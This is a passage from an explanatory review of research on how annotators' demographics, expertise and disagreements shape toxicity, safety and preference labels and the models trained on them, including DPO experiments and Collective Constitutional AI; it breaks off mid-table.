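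A group difference can be statistically significant and still explain such a small share of the variance, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. Suppose Goyal and colleagues' LGBTQ pool had called 20% of comments toxic. By the odds ratio they reported, the control pool would have called 19.3% toxic. Each pool supplied 127,500 labels, so if the labels were independent, the gap of 0.7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 0.16 points and be highly significant. But the annotator's pool would explain less than 0.01% of the variance in the labels.

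The labels were not independent, because each annotator supplied many of them. If each pool had 100 people, and the rates at which they called comments toxic had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points, twice the gap itself. A study with many labels can still have too few annotators to compare groups reliably.

As the earlier 40/60 example showed, a trait that explains a small share of the variance can still flip the majority label in a one-sided pool. The reported shares convert roughly into differences between groups. If a fraction a of one group and a fraction b of another, equally large group find an item offensive, the difference between the groups is a − b. Two people from the same group then agree more often than two people from different groups by (a − b)² on average. When the item divides the whole pool evenly, (a − b)²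 is also the share of the variance that group membership explains. The square root of the agreement gap, or of the variance share for an evenly divided item, gives the size of the difference between the groups.

| Reported figure | Equivalent difference between two groups |
|---|---|
| 1.7% of variance (DICES) | 13 percentage points |
| 2.6% of variance (POPQUORN) | 16 percentage points |
| 3.1-point gap in agreement (largest found) | 18 percentage points |
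| 6.2% of variance (D3CODE) | 25 percentage points |

These conversions are only a guide, since traits often have more than two groups and people do not split evenly on most items. The reported figures are also averages over many items, so the groups may agree on most of them and differ by much more than 25 points on a few.

Some of the variation that demographics don't explain comes from the stable beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured, and some is noise. To separate the two, researchers would need to have the same people label the same items more than once.

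### What annotators expect of a safe answer

Annotators can also disagree because they have different ideas of what they are judging. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the unstated rules behind each person's labels. They first had a language model check each DICES-350 conversation for a long list of features, such as a false claim, a request for advice or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each annotator, they then fitted a short set of rules to predict which combinations of features that person would label unsafe.

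Comparing these rules with the ones that fitted the experts' labels revealed three kinds of disagreement. Some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions told them to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix this. Other annotators understood the task but thought that a chatbot should openly refuse or correct a harmful remark, so they labelled conversations unsafe when the chatbot merely changed the subject. A third group objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to keep talking about a harmful topic. The experts accepted both kinds of reply. The written policy did not settle either case, so the experts were not clearly more right than the annotators.

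Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with at most a high school education labelled it safe. Annotators can therefore label a reply unsafe because the chatbot was too helpful or because it was too polite to correct the user.

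Preference data can reward the opposite behaviour. In PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to refusals to engage, and slightly lower ratings to answers that began with a disclaimer that an AI has no opinions. They were rating how good an answer was, and many had deliberately chosen controversial topics. Someone who rated a refusal as the worst answer in this setting might well call it the safest answer in a project about safety.

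The method for inferring rules worked reasonably well in tests with AI annotators. It predicted their labels for 71% to 83% of texts. When the researchers told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference. The rules inferred for human annotators are more speculative because, with only 350 conversations per person and many possible features, some will fit by chance.

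The rules also cover only part of the disagreement. They can only list reasons to label something unsafe, so they could not directly represent the view that an insult is acceptable between friends. All three kinds of disagreement involved annotators who were stricter than the experts, but across DICES-350 the majority of annotators was far more often the more lenient side.

### Who and what the studies leave out

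Researchers usually selected material that was likely to divide people. D3CODE drew half of its comments from those that earlier annotators had tended to disagree on, POPQUORN favoured borderline comments, and DICES used deliberately provocative conversations. Annotators would disagree much less about messages from an ordinary forum, most of which resemble "Thanks, that fixed it". But D3CODE took its comments from English-language sources, which probably contain few of the remarks that people in Cairo or São Paulo would find most offensive. That may have made the regions look more alike than they are.

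The annotators were also unusual. Sap and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues, and Pei and Jurgens recruited only in the US. D3CODE included 21 countries but accepted only people who said they were highly proficient in English. In many of those countries, such people are a minority who are more educated and see more foreign media than most of the population. PRISM also required English, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Nearly everyone in these studies had signed up to do paid tasks online.

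Broad demographic categories can also hide differences. If two subgroups within a category differ from the average in opposite directions, their differences cancel out and the category seems not to matter. DICES put Generation X and all older raters in one group. D3CODE did not ask about caste or sexual orientation, and it set recruitment quotas only for men and women because asking about other gender identities could endanger people in some countries. The 6.2% figure is therefore an upper limit only for the traits researchers recorded, in the categories they used.

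Even an accurate group average is a poor guide to how a particular member will rate something. In Sap and colleagues' larger group, Black annotators found the anti-Black posts more offensive on average than white annotators did, but the difference was small enough that a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator only about 58% of the time. A client who added one Black annotator to a white pool and treated that person's labels as the views of Black users would often get even the direction of the difference wrong. Models that predict individuals' labels from their demographics have the same problem.

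## Accuracy studies: whether mixed or better-placed annotators get more right

People who argue for diverse annotators often claim both that a varied pool represents more of the people a model will affect and that it labels more items correctly. Either claim can be true without the other. A representative sample of the forum's users would show how many of them find the donkey message toxic, but most of the sample could still be wrong about whether the sender was joking. The sender could settle that question alone, but would not represent anyone else.

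Testing whether mixed or better-placed annotators get more labels right requires a standard that does not come from those annotators. Researchers have used fact-checkers' verdicts, medical diagnoses and writers' own accounts of what they felt or meant. All of these can be wrong, and for a label such as "offensive" there may be no outside standard.

### Politically balanced groups judging the news

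*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay people with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Facebook's algorithms had chosen the articles because they were widely shared, looked likely to be false, or dealt with civic or health topics. The lay people were 1,128 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines. The three fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

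The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average. Allen and colleagues used that correlation as their benchmark. They formed groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans and correlated each group's average rating with the fact-checkers' average.

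| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| 8 lay people who saw the publisher's name | 0.58 |
| 12 lay people who did not see it | 0.57 |
| 22 lay people who saw it | 0.66 |

The results for 8 and 12 people did not differ significantly from the benchmark, and the result for 22 was significantly higher. But the benchmark is too low, because it compares single fact-checkers with each other, whereas the lay groups were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which contains less random error. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the others, they would correlate with the average of the three at 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.72. By that measure, 22 lay people nearly matched one professional. This is still impressive, since the lay people took about 36 seconds per article and ten of their ratings cost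 about 90 cents.

Because every group was balanced, these results show only the effect of group size. Allen and colleagues tested political make-up separately, with groups of 26. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, but all-Democrat groups did not do significantly better than balanced ones. Balance therefore brought no visible gain over using only the better-performing party, though it could help a client who doesn't know in advance which party that will be. If the fact-checkers leaned left, they would agree more with Democrats whatever the truth was. But the gap between the parties also appeared for non-political articles, so political bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

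Allen and colleagues wanted balanced groups largely because many Americans distrust fact-checkers, and they cite a finding that 70% of Republicans consider fact-checkers biased. A balanced group may be worth having for that reason, which concerns representation, even if it is no more accurate.

Choosing people for their knowledge helped small groups more than large ones. Groups of 26 did about equally well whether or not they included only people with above-average political knowledge. But selecting for knowledge roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the benchmark, which matters to projects with only a few annotators per item.

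In a similar task, agreement among lay people was a poor guide to their accuracy. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), American crowd workers used a search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians. The workers agreed little with one another, but their labels separated true statements from false ones well once the researchers merged neighbouring points on the rating scale.

News also poses a problem that many other labelling tasks don't, because people design false stories to be believed. NYU CSMaP's *A Modest Ox* contrasts this with guessing the weight of an ox, the classic demonstration of a crowd's wisdom. When a story fools both parties, averaging their answers cannot remove the shared error.

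A client could require the two sides to agree instead of averaging their ratings. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study of 13 countries in which the system moderated too little of the polarising content around elections. The rule makes this predictable, because the two sides are least likely to agree about such content.

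### When a mixed group should be more accurate

Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett compared demographically mixed and uniform groups on nine tasks, such as predicting the score of a football game and the votes for presidential candidates. They averaged the estimates of eight people at a time. Mixed groups were sometimes more accurate, but usually only slightly, according to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018).

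*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* sets out three conditions for a small mixed group to do better. People's social identity must predict their judgments, the effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates must fall on either side of the truth. For example, if one group's average is 10 points too high and another's is 6 points too low, an equal mix is only 2 points too high, which is better than either group alone. If the second group is instead 6 points too high, the mix is 8 points too high, which is worse than the second group alone. The paper's surveys suggested that real judgments rarely meet all three conditions.

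When a yes-or-no label has a correct answer, two groups' averages can't fall on opposite sides of the truth, because no group can be more than 100% right. Mixing can still help across many items if the groups know different things. Suppose half the items require knowledge that only group A has, and the other half knowledge that only group B has. The table shows how many items a majority vote would get right with a very large number of annotators.

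| Chance that an annotator is right | Only A, or only B | Equal mix | Each item sent to the group that knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% with the knowledge, 45% without | Half | All | All |
| 80% with the knowledge, 10% without | Half | None | All |

In the top row, people without the knowledge are nearly guessing, so those who have it decide the vote, and 62.5% of the mixed pool labels each item correctly. In the bottom row, people without the knowledge are confidently wrong, perhaps because a slang word has a more familiar meaning elsewhere. Only 45% of the mixed pool labels each item correctly, so its vote is wrong on every item. A client who knows which annotators understand which items should therefore send the items to those annotators instead of a mixed pool.

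Annotators can differ in useful ways other than demographics, such as how they think. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which combining intuitive and analytical judgments gave better results than using either kind alone, apparently because the two kinds had less correlated errors. In one experiment, this held even though the analytical judgments were individually more accurate. But with news, Allen and colleagues found that mixing intuitive and analytical thinkers was, if anything, slightly worse than using only analytical ones.

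The clearest recent example is a medical study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Across more than 2,000 written cases, groups that combined physicians with language models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models had different strengths and weaknesses. This supports mixing annotators who make different mistakes, but it is not evidence that physicians' mistakes differ by background.

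Some well-known results favouring diverse teams involve people who interact, whereas annotators usually work alone. *Hidden figures* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues, who randomly assigned traders to ethnically mixed or uniform markets. Prices in the mixed markets fitted true values 58% better, and traders there were less likely to accept inflated offers. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) found in *The wisdom of polarized crowds* that politically balanced teams of Wikipedia editors produced better articles than one-sided teams.

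Few recent studies vary the annotators' backgrounds and score the labels against a known answer, and many existing datasets can't be used to make that comparison. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half did not report annotators' demographics. Only five of the argument-quality datasets reviewed in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) had annotators chosen for their social characteristics, and three had excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with other people's. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz and colleagues recruited 25 people in equal numbers from five groups, including psychologists, adolescents and parents of adolescents, to reduce bias from any one perspective. They studied how the annotators' work changed with practice, but did not compare them with a uniform team.

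### What outsiders misread

The Chicago project mentioned earlier, in which annotators labelled tweets by young people connected with gangs, shows how much a reader can miss. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) had two pairs of people label 1,851 tweets containing images, marking aggression, loss and substance use. One pair came from the community and consisted of an outreach worker at a violence prevention organisation and a young man the organisation had recommended. The other two were graduate students in social work, who learned about local history and gang rivalries, observed twenty of the Twitter users for a week and practised on 100 posts.

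In interviews, the community experts explained details that had influenced their labels:

- A handmade card in one picture was of a kind that people send from prison, so the post was about loss.
- A drawing of several faces showed local rappers who had been killed.
- "Throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows membership, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect.

The students sometimes misunderstood "asl", which in these tweets was a phonetic spelling of "as hell".

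The largest difference was over aggression. The community experts labeled 13% and 20% of the tweets as aggression, and the students 3% and 5%. The two pairs disagreed about aggression in 19% of all tweets, but in 42% of those that showed a hand gesture. Hand gestures did not cause disagreement between the students, because neither treated them as important. As Patton and colleagues point out, hiring more annotators without local knowledge would probably not have revealed the problem. The student pair was racially mixed, one African American and one white, but still lacked that knowledge.

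The study measured disagreement and had no independent record of which labels were right. The outreach worker seems right about the prison card, but it is less clear who was right about how many tweets were aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community experts may have been especially cautious because someone they knew could die if they missed a threat, while the students may have been trying to avoid stereotypes. The experts also admitted choosing some labels by mistake. Because each group had only two people, individual habits could also explain part of the difference.

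Outsiders sometimes see more harm than insiders do. When a picture contained a joint and the two pairs disagreed about substance use, the students were almost always the ones who had applied the label. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared hate speech labels from activists with labels from crowd workers. According to the summary by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in *When the Majority is Wrong*, less experienced annotators were more likely to label something hate speech. Waseem's comparison also depends on trusting the activists, since no outside record can establish whether a tweet is hateful.

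### Annotators who resemble the writer

Asking writers what they felt gives a standard that does not depend on other readers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to share a total of 729 of their own posts and choose the emotions in each from a list of 27, or "neutral". Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, and so did three who differed from the writer on at least two of those traits.

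The researchers scored annotators with F1, which reaches 1 only if an annotator finds all of the writer's emotions and adds no others. Annotators who matched the writer averaged 0.30, and those who did not averaged 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with how far both groups were from the writers' own labels. After majority votes, the scores averaged over all emotions were 0.32 and 0.28.

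Five language models, now several generations old, did better overall than either set of people, with a combined score of 0.40. But for grief, sadness and curiosity, the matched annotators did as well as the models or better. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

The writers' labels were not perfect. Some writers marked a post as neutral although it contained clear emotional language, and annotators could hardly be expected to guess that label. Others chose labels for feelings that a stranger could not see in the post. One person used a smiley face when introducing a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. With such a post, knowing the writer would probably help an annotator more than being the same age.

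Shared language may be more useful than shared demographics. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) tested whether Arabic speakers could recognise sarcasm, checking their answers against labels from the people who wrote the texts. Annotators tended to do better on their own dialect or one they knew, and often confused dialects they did not know. Abu Farha and Magdy recommend recruiting native speakers of each dialect. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) suggests that, since native speakers of a particular dialect can be hard to find, they should first be given the texts that differ most from standard Arabic.

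Projects have been slow to follow this advice. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that Arabic sexism datasets rarely match annotators to dialects. Its own dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in three dialects, each labelled by three native speakers of the comment's dialect. But nobody from outside that dialect labelled the comment, so the dataset cannot show how much the matching improved the labels.

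### The group a text is about

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that if a text may demean a group, its members are usually well placed to judge whether it does, because they would be the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. Being the most affected is a reason to represent them even if they have no special insight. Their experience is a reason to expect their judgments to be correct, but it could fail to help with a particular text, for instance if the meaning depends on a dialect that the annotators from that group do not speak.

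A majority vote can hide a small group's view, so Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts which group a comment targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. They used an existing dataset in which five Americans had rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). A baseline model with no information about the annotators missed the target group's average rating by 0.76 points on average. The new model, which used annotators' demographics and their answers to questions about life online, missed it by 0.59, or 22% less.

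This result shows that a model can partly predict what the targeted group will say. It does not show whether the group is right, because the group's own ratings were the standard. That is enough if a forum wants to know whether gay users would feel insulted by a comment, since their answers are correct by definition. If the forum wants to know whether the writer intended an insult, gay annotators may still have an advantage. The earlier comment from someone who feared for gay relatives, which nobody in the LGBTQ pool found toxic, looks like an example.

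Fleisig and colleagues also predict how much members of a group will disagree with one another. They warn against using predictions in place of recruiting people, and suggest using the predictions to find comments that members of the group should review. Their model's guesses about which groups a comment targets also need checking. In a test on 100 comments, the guesses were exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. It is also unclear whose view should count most when a text accuses one group of harming another.

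### Whether training and expertise would work as well

Clear instructions, training and expert annotators may improve labels more cheaply than a varied pool. Sometimes a single sentence of context is enough, and adding it costs much less than recruiting a new pool. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to find a text in African American English offensive if they were told about the dialect or that the writer was probably Black.

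The objection is strongest when a task has a definite answer and the client can write down, teach or test the knowledge it requires. A client who needs fractures labelled on X-rays should look first for people who read X-rays well. Choosing annotators of different ages or ethnicities would help only if they also made different mistakes, and evidence from prediction tasks suggests that they often do not. The client can also test the annotators on cases with a confirmed outcome.

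Training works less well when the people writing the instructions do not know what they are missing. Patton's students had far more preparation than most crowd workers receive and still overlooked the hand gestures. Screening questions have the same weakness, because they can test only for knowledge their writer already has. The Chicago project also needed expertise, but of a kind that the outreach worker had and a social work degree did not provide. Once the community experts had explained the gestures, the researchers could teach other annotators about them.

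The objection fails when the aim is to record how different people react, because training everyone to give the same answer would remove that information.

Clients can have insiders label only some of the data. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets the community experts and the students would disagree about. The model used nine features of the images, such as guns and hand gestures, and did much better than chance after training on only 50 tweets. A project could use such a model to send the experts mainly the items that other annotators are likely to misread. However, people had tagged the features by hand, and the nine features did not include the prison card or the dead rappers.

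## Training experiments: models built from different groups' judgments

A difference between two groups' labels could disappear in training if the model learned mostly what the labels have in common. Researchers can test this by training a separate copy of the same model on each group's labels and comparing how the copies behave.

### Seven models and three pairs of groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three annotators per answer. On a typical quality, annotators disagreed on the five-point rating for 85% of the answers.

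Every question to the chatbot was about gender. The researchers chose an "uncensored" chatbot, without safety filtering, so annotators would see some bad answers. They also told it to write some answers as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others as an empathetic person.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. They trained one copy of each model on women's ratings and another on men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for white and Black annotators. The two groups in each pair contributed equal numbers of ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each of the copies' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and judged whether the answer was emotionally aware.

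| Groups compared | How the annotators differed | How the resulting models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's | The men's model scored 0.035 higher for toxicity |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.27 times liberals' | The conservatives' model gave 4.9 percentage points fewer emotionally aware answers |
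| Black and white annotators | Black annotators' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.44 times white annotators' | The Black annotators' model gave 4.6 percentage points fewer emotionally aware answers |

According to the paper's abstract, men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. That figure comes from the odds ratio of 0.82, so it is a reduction in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would too. The gap could be at most 5 percentage points, whatever share of women called the answer toxic. The limit is 6 points between conservatives and liberals and 9 points between Black and white annotators.

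The gaps between the models were also small compared with the effect of training. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the average toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the men's and women's models. Men and women evidently agreed on most of what made an answer toxic, and a model trained on either group's ratings learned to avoid toxic answers.

Changing which group rated the answers affected only the quality being rated. Copies trained on men's and women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, and copies trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ detectably in toxicity. But the two qualities are not really separate, because training on toxicity ratings alone raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 6.8 points over the original models, almost as much as the 8.3 points from training on ratings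 of emotional awareness. Training on either kind of rating apparently made the models more considerate, whichever group supplied the ratings.

### Why generous ratings can lead to lower scores

Black and conservative annotators rated answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This can happen because DPO learns from which of two answers people rated higher, not from how high the ratings were.

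Suppose a user is upset about losing a job, and a chatbot produces a cold answer, a polite one and a warm one. A strict group and a generous group rank the answers in the same order, but the generous group would add two points to every rating, up to the scale's maximum of 5.

| Answer | Strict group | Generous group |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1 | 3 |
| Polite | 3 | 5 |
| Warm | 5 | 5 |

DPO can learn from the strict group's ratings that the warm answer is better than the polite one, and the polite one better than the cold one. The generous group rated the warm and polite answers equally, so DPO can learn from its ratings only that both are better than the cold one. A model trained on those ratings isn't trained to prefer the warm answer to the polite one, and a scorer with the strict group's standards will score it lower than a model trained on the strict group's ratings. If the scale went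 up to 7, the generous group would rate the cold, polite and warm answers 3, 5 and 7, and DPO could learn the same order from both groups.

Generous annotators may also see no difference between the polite answer and the warm one. In that case, the model trained on their judgments has learned their view accurately, and its lower score reflects the scorer's standards.

GPT-4o-mini scored all the models in the experiment. If it rates emotional awareness more as white or liberal annotators do, it will give higher scores to models trained on their ratings. Black annotators might have preferred the model trained on Black annotators' ratings. Ali and colleagues state that the models trained on white, liberal and female annotators' ratings achieved higher emotional awareness or lower toxicity, but this is true only by GPT-4o-mini's scoring. To find out whether each group's model suits that group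 better, people from both groups would have to judge both models' answers.

### Doubts about the size of the gaps

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time. Random mistakes at a rate of 15% would make the 5-point gap look smaller than it is rather than create it. For example, if GPT-4o-mini misjudged 15% of aware answers and 15% of unaware ones, a true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.9. Mistakes that favoured one group's style would be more serious, and 50 answers are far too few to detect them.

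The two groups in each pair also judged partly different answers. The 138 Black annotators gave at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness, spread over a pool of 1,761 answers. If Ali and colleagues matched these with 690 randomly chosen ratings from white annotators, about two thirds of the answers in one set would be missing from the other. Some of the gap between the two models could therefore come from which answers the annotators read rather than how they judged them. This problem should affect the comparison of men and women less, because each group gave about 2,500 ratings and would have covered roughly three quarters of the answers.

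Agreement among the seven models does not remove this doubt. All seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, so if one set happened to contain unusual annotators or answers, all seven would be affected. The statistical tests accounted for differences within and between models, but did not show what would happen with another sample of annotators. Training two models on separate random samples of white annotators and measuring the gap between them would have been a useful control.

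The questions and models were also unusual. Men and women probably differ most on questions about gender, so the gap between the models trained on their ratings might be smaller on questions about cooking or tax. The effect of race could be larger on questions about racism, which the study did not include. All seven models were uncensored versions, which left a lot of toxicity for training to remove. A commercial chatbot has already had extensive safety training, and a few thousand ratings would probably change it less. Two of the seven models did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they may have been too weak to learn subtle differences between groups.

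### Whether keeping every rating made the models less toxic

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways to handle disagreement, using everyone's toxicity ratings. They conclude that keeping all the ratings works best, and was 53% more effective than majority vote, because disagreement carries information. The last column of the table, calculated from the size of the dataset, suggests another explanation.

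| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score | Approximate number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one annotator's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 | 260 |

When the researchers kept every rating, each one became a separate training example, so this method had about three times as much data as majority vote. Full consensus had about a twentieth as much, because annotators were unanimous on so few answers. It may have done poorly only because 260 examples are too few. A fair test would give every method the same number of examples.

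Averaging did much better than majority vote with the same number of labels, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. But averaging does not preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. Each annotator influences the result both when ratings are averaged and when every rating is kept. Majority vote ignores the minority, and when three annotators gave three different ratings, the researchers chose one at random. This is probably why majority vote did hardly better than using a single annotator.

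The results therefore support using all the ratings, but they are weak evidence that a model benefits from knowing where people disagree. Other researchers have tested that more directly.

A similar problem affects the comparison of rating scales. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ratings. But every annotator had used the five-point scale, and the researchers produced the shorter scales afterwards by merging its points. For the binary scale they also dropped all neutral ratings, which left less data. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after collecting it, and cannot show how annotators would have answered if given only two options.

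The training method made a larger difference than the annotators' group. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model generates several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the batch average. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. GRPO's result may depend heavily on its settings, so it doesn't show that the method is worse in general. Still, a developer who balances the annotator pool will gain little if the training method barely uses the ratings.

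### Models trained on judgments of fairness

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, ran a similar experiment with small classifiers and got a less clear-cut result. They showed annotators pairs of comments that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as two versions of an insult aimed at different religions. Annotators decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say.

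The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed and collected answers from 1,000 people. People's own opinions differed most clearly by education. Compared with people who had a bachelor's degree, those who had finished only high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting different treatment, and those without a high school education had 0.56 times the odds. Political independents were less willing to accept it than Democrats. There was no detectable difference between men and women or between white and non-white annotators.

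Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on labels from different groups. The contentious pairs alone were too hard for the classifiers to learn from, so the researchers added older data. Most of the older labels recorded annotators' guesses about the average American's opinion rather than their own opinions, so the classifiers had to learn those guesses. The table shows balanced accuracy for the two racial groups, where random guessing would score 50%.

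| Training labels | Tested on non-white annotators' labels | Tested on white annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% |

A model trained on white annotators' labels predicted non-white annotators' labels better than a model trained on non-white annotators' own labels did. Similarly, models trained on labels from Democrats, Republicans or independents all predicted independents' labels best. All the annotators were guessing the opinion of the same imaginary American, so a model might learn most from whichever group supplied the most labels or the most consistent ones.

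Lerner and colleagues tested the models on everyone's labels and found statistically significant differences in accuracy for gender, race and age. But this is weak evidence that the models learned different views of fairness, because less training data alone can make a model less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the size of each group's dataset may have contributed.

They next combined nine models by vote, one for each group defined by gender, race, age or politics, so that every group had the same weight. They compared this combined model with a single model trained on all the labels. The combined model was significantly more accurate for every group except people under 38. It also did better for 9 of 24 narrower groups, such as white independent women aged 38 or over, and the single model did not do significantly better for any.

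Equal weighting may not explain the gains, since combining models also cancels some of their random errors, as averaging annotators' labels does. The largest of the 24 groups, non-white Democratic men aged 38 or over, gained 3.3 points, even though its 377 members already had considerable influence on the single model. A combination of nine models trained on random samples of the annotators would have been a better comparison than the single model. The combined model is still a practical choice for someone who wants better predictions for most groups and can run nine models.

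### Who judges which items

A client can recruit a balanced pool of annotators and still change what a model learns by choosing who judges which items. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using existing ratings of chatbot safety and of hazards in road videos. They varied who judged which items, using only honest judgments and holding constant each annotator's workload, the number of people judging each item and, in the safety data, the demographic make-up of the panels. This shifted the trained models' scores, but the size of the shift varied widely between tests, and in one it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

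Models vary somewhat even if nobody is trying to influence them. Liu and colleagues assigned annotators to chatbot conversations several times without regard to the annotators' opinions, and the resulting models disagreed with one another on between 0.2% and 13% of decisions, depending on the data. Only three people judged each conversation, about as many as judged each answer for Ali and colleagues. This is another reason to control for chance in experiments that compare groups.

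A client or outside auditor would therefore need to know which items each person judged, as well as who took part. In the road-video task, assigning some items in advance by a neutral rule reduced how far the model could be shifted, without reducing anyone's participation.

### Rules written by the public

In the experiments so far, different annotators answered the same question. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, lets researchers vary the question instead. The developer writes a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "choose the response that is least harmful". A language model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and its choices serve as preference data. The constitution serves much the same purpose as a category scheme, and researchers can change who writes it while the same model applies it.

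In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues compared a constitution written by members of the public with the one Anthropic used for its Claude models. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave, using Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution could not satisfy, such as keeping up with current events. That left 275 statements.

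The researchers did not simply keep the most popular ones. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This set the minimum score at 0.723. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.74 and was included. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed, it scored 0.67 and was left out, even though its overall support was also about 86%.

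*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as more transparent than training on crowd workers' choices, because anyone can read and dispute the principles, but objects that the collective version involves a kind of majority rule. The group-aware score only partly answers this objection. It stops the larger group from imposing a principle that many in the smaller one reject, but a principle can still get in when 14% of each group objects, so a small minority spread across both groups has no special protection. The rule also keeps out principles on which the two groups are sharply divided, so the constitution offers little guidance on whose view a chatbot should follow where people most need it.

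The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessible answers more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. Kyrychenko and Bogucka later found that fine-tuned models followed negative principles better than positive ones, which suggests that a model might follow the public's version less faithfully.

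### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human-annotated helpfulness data. They tested for social bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, where a biased model answers with a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

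The other differences were small.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
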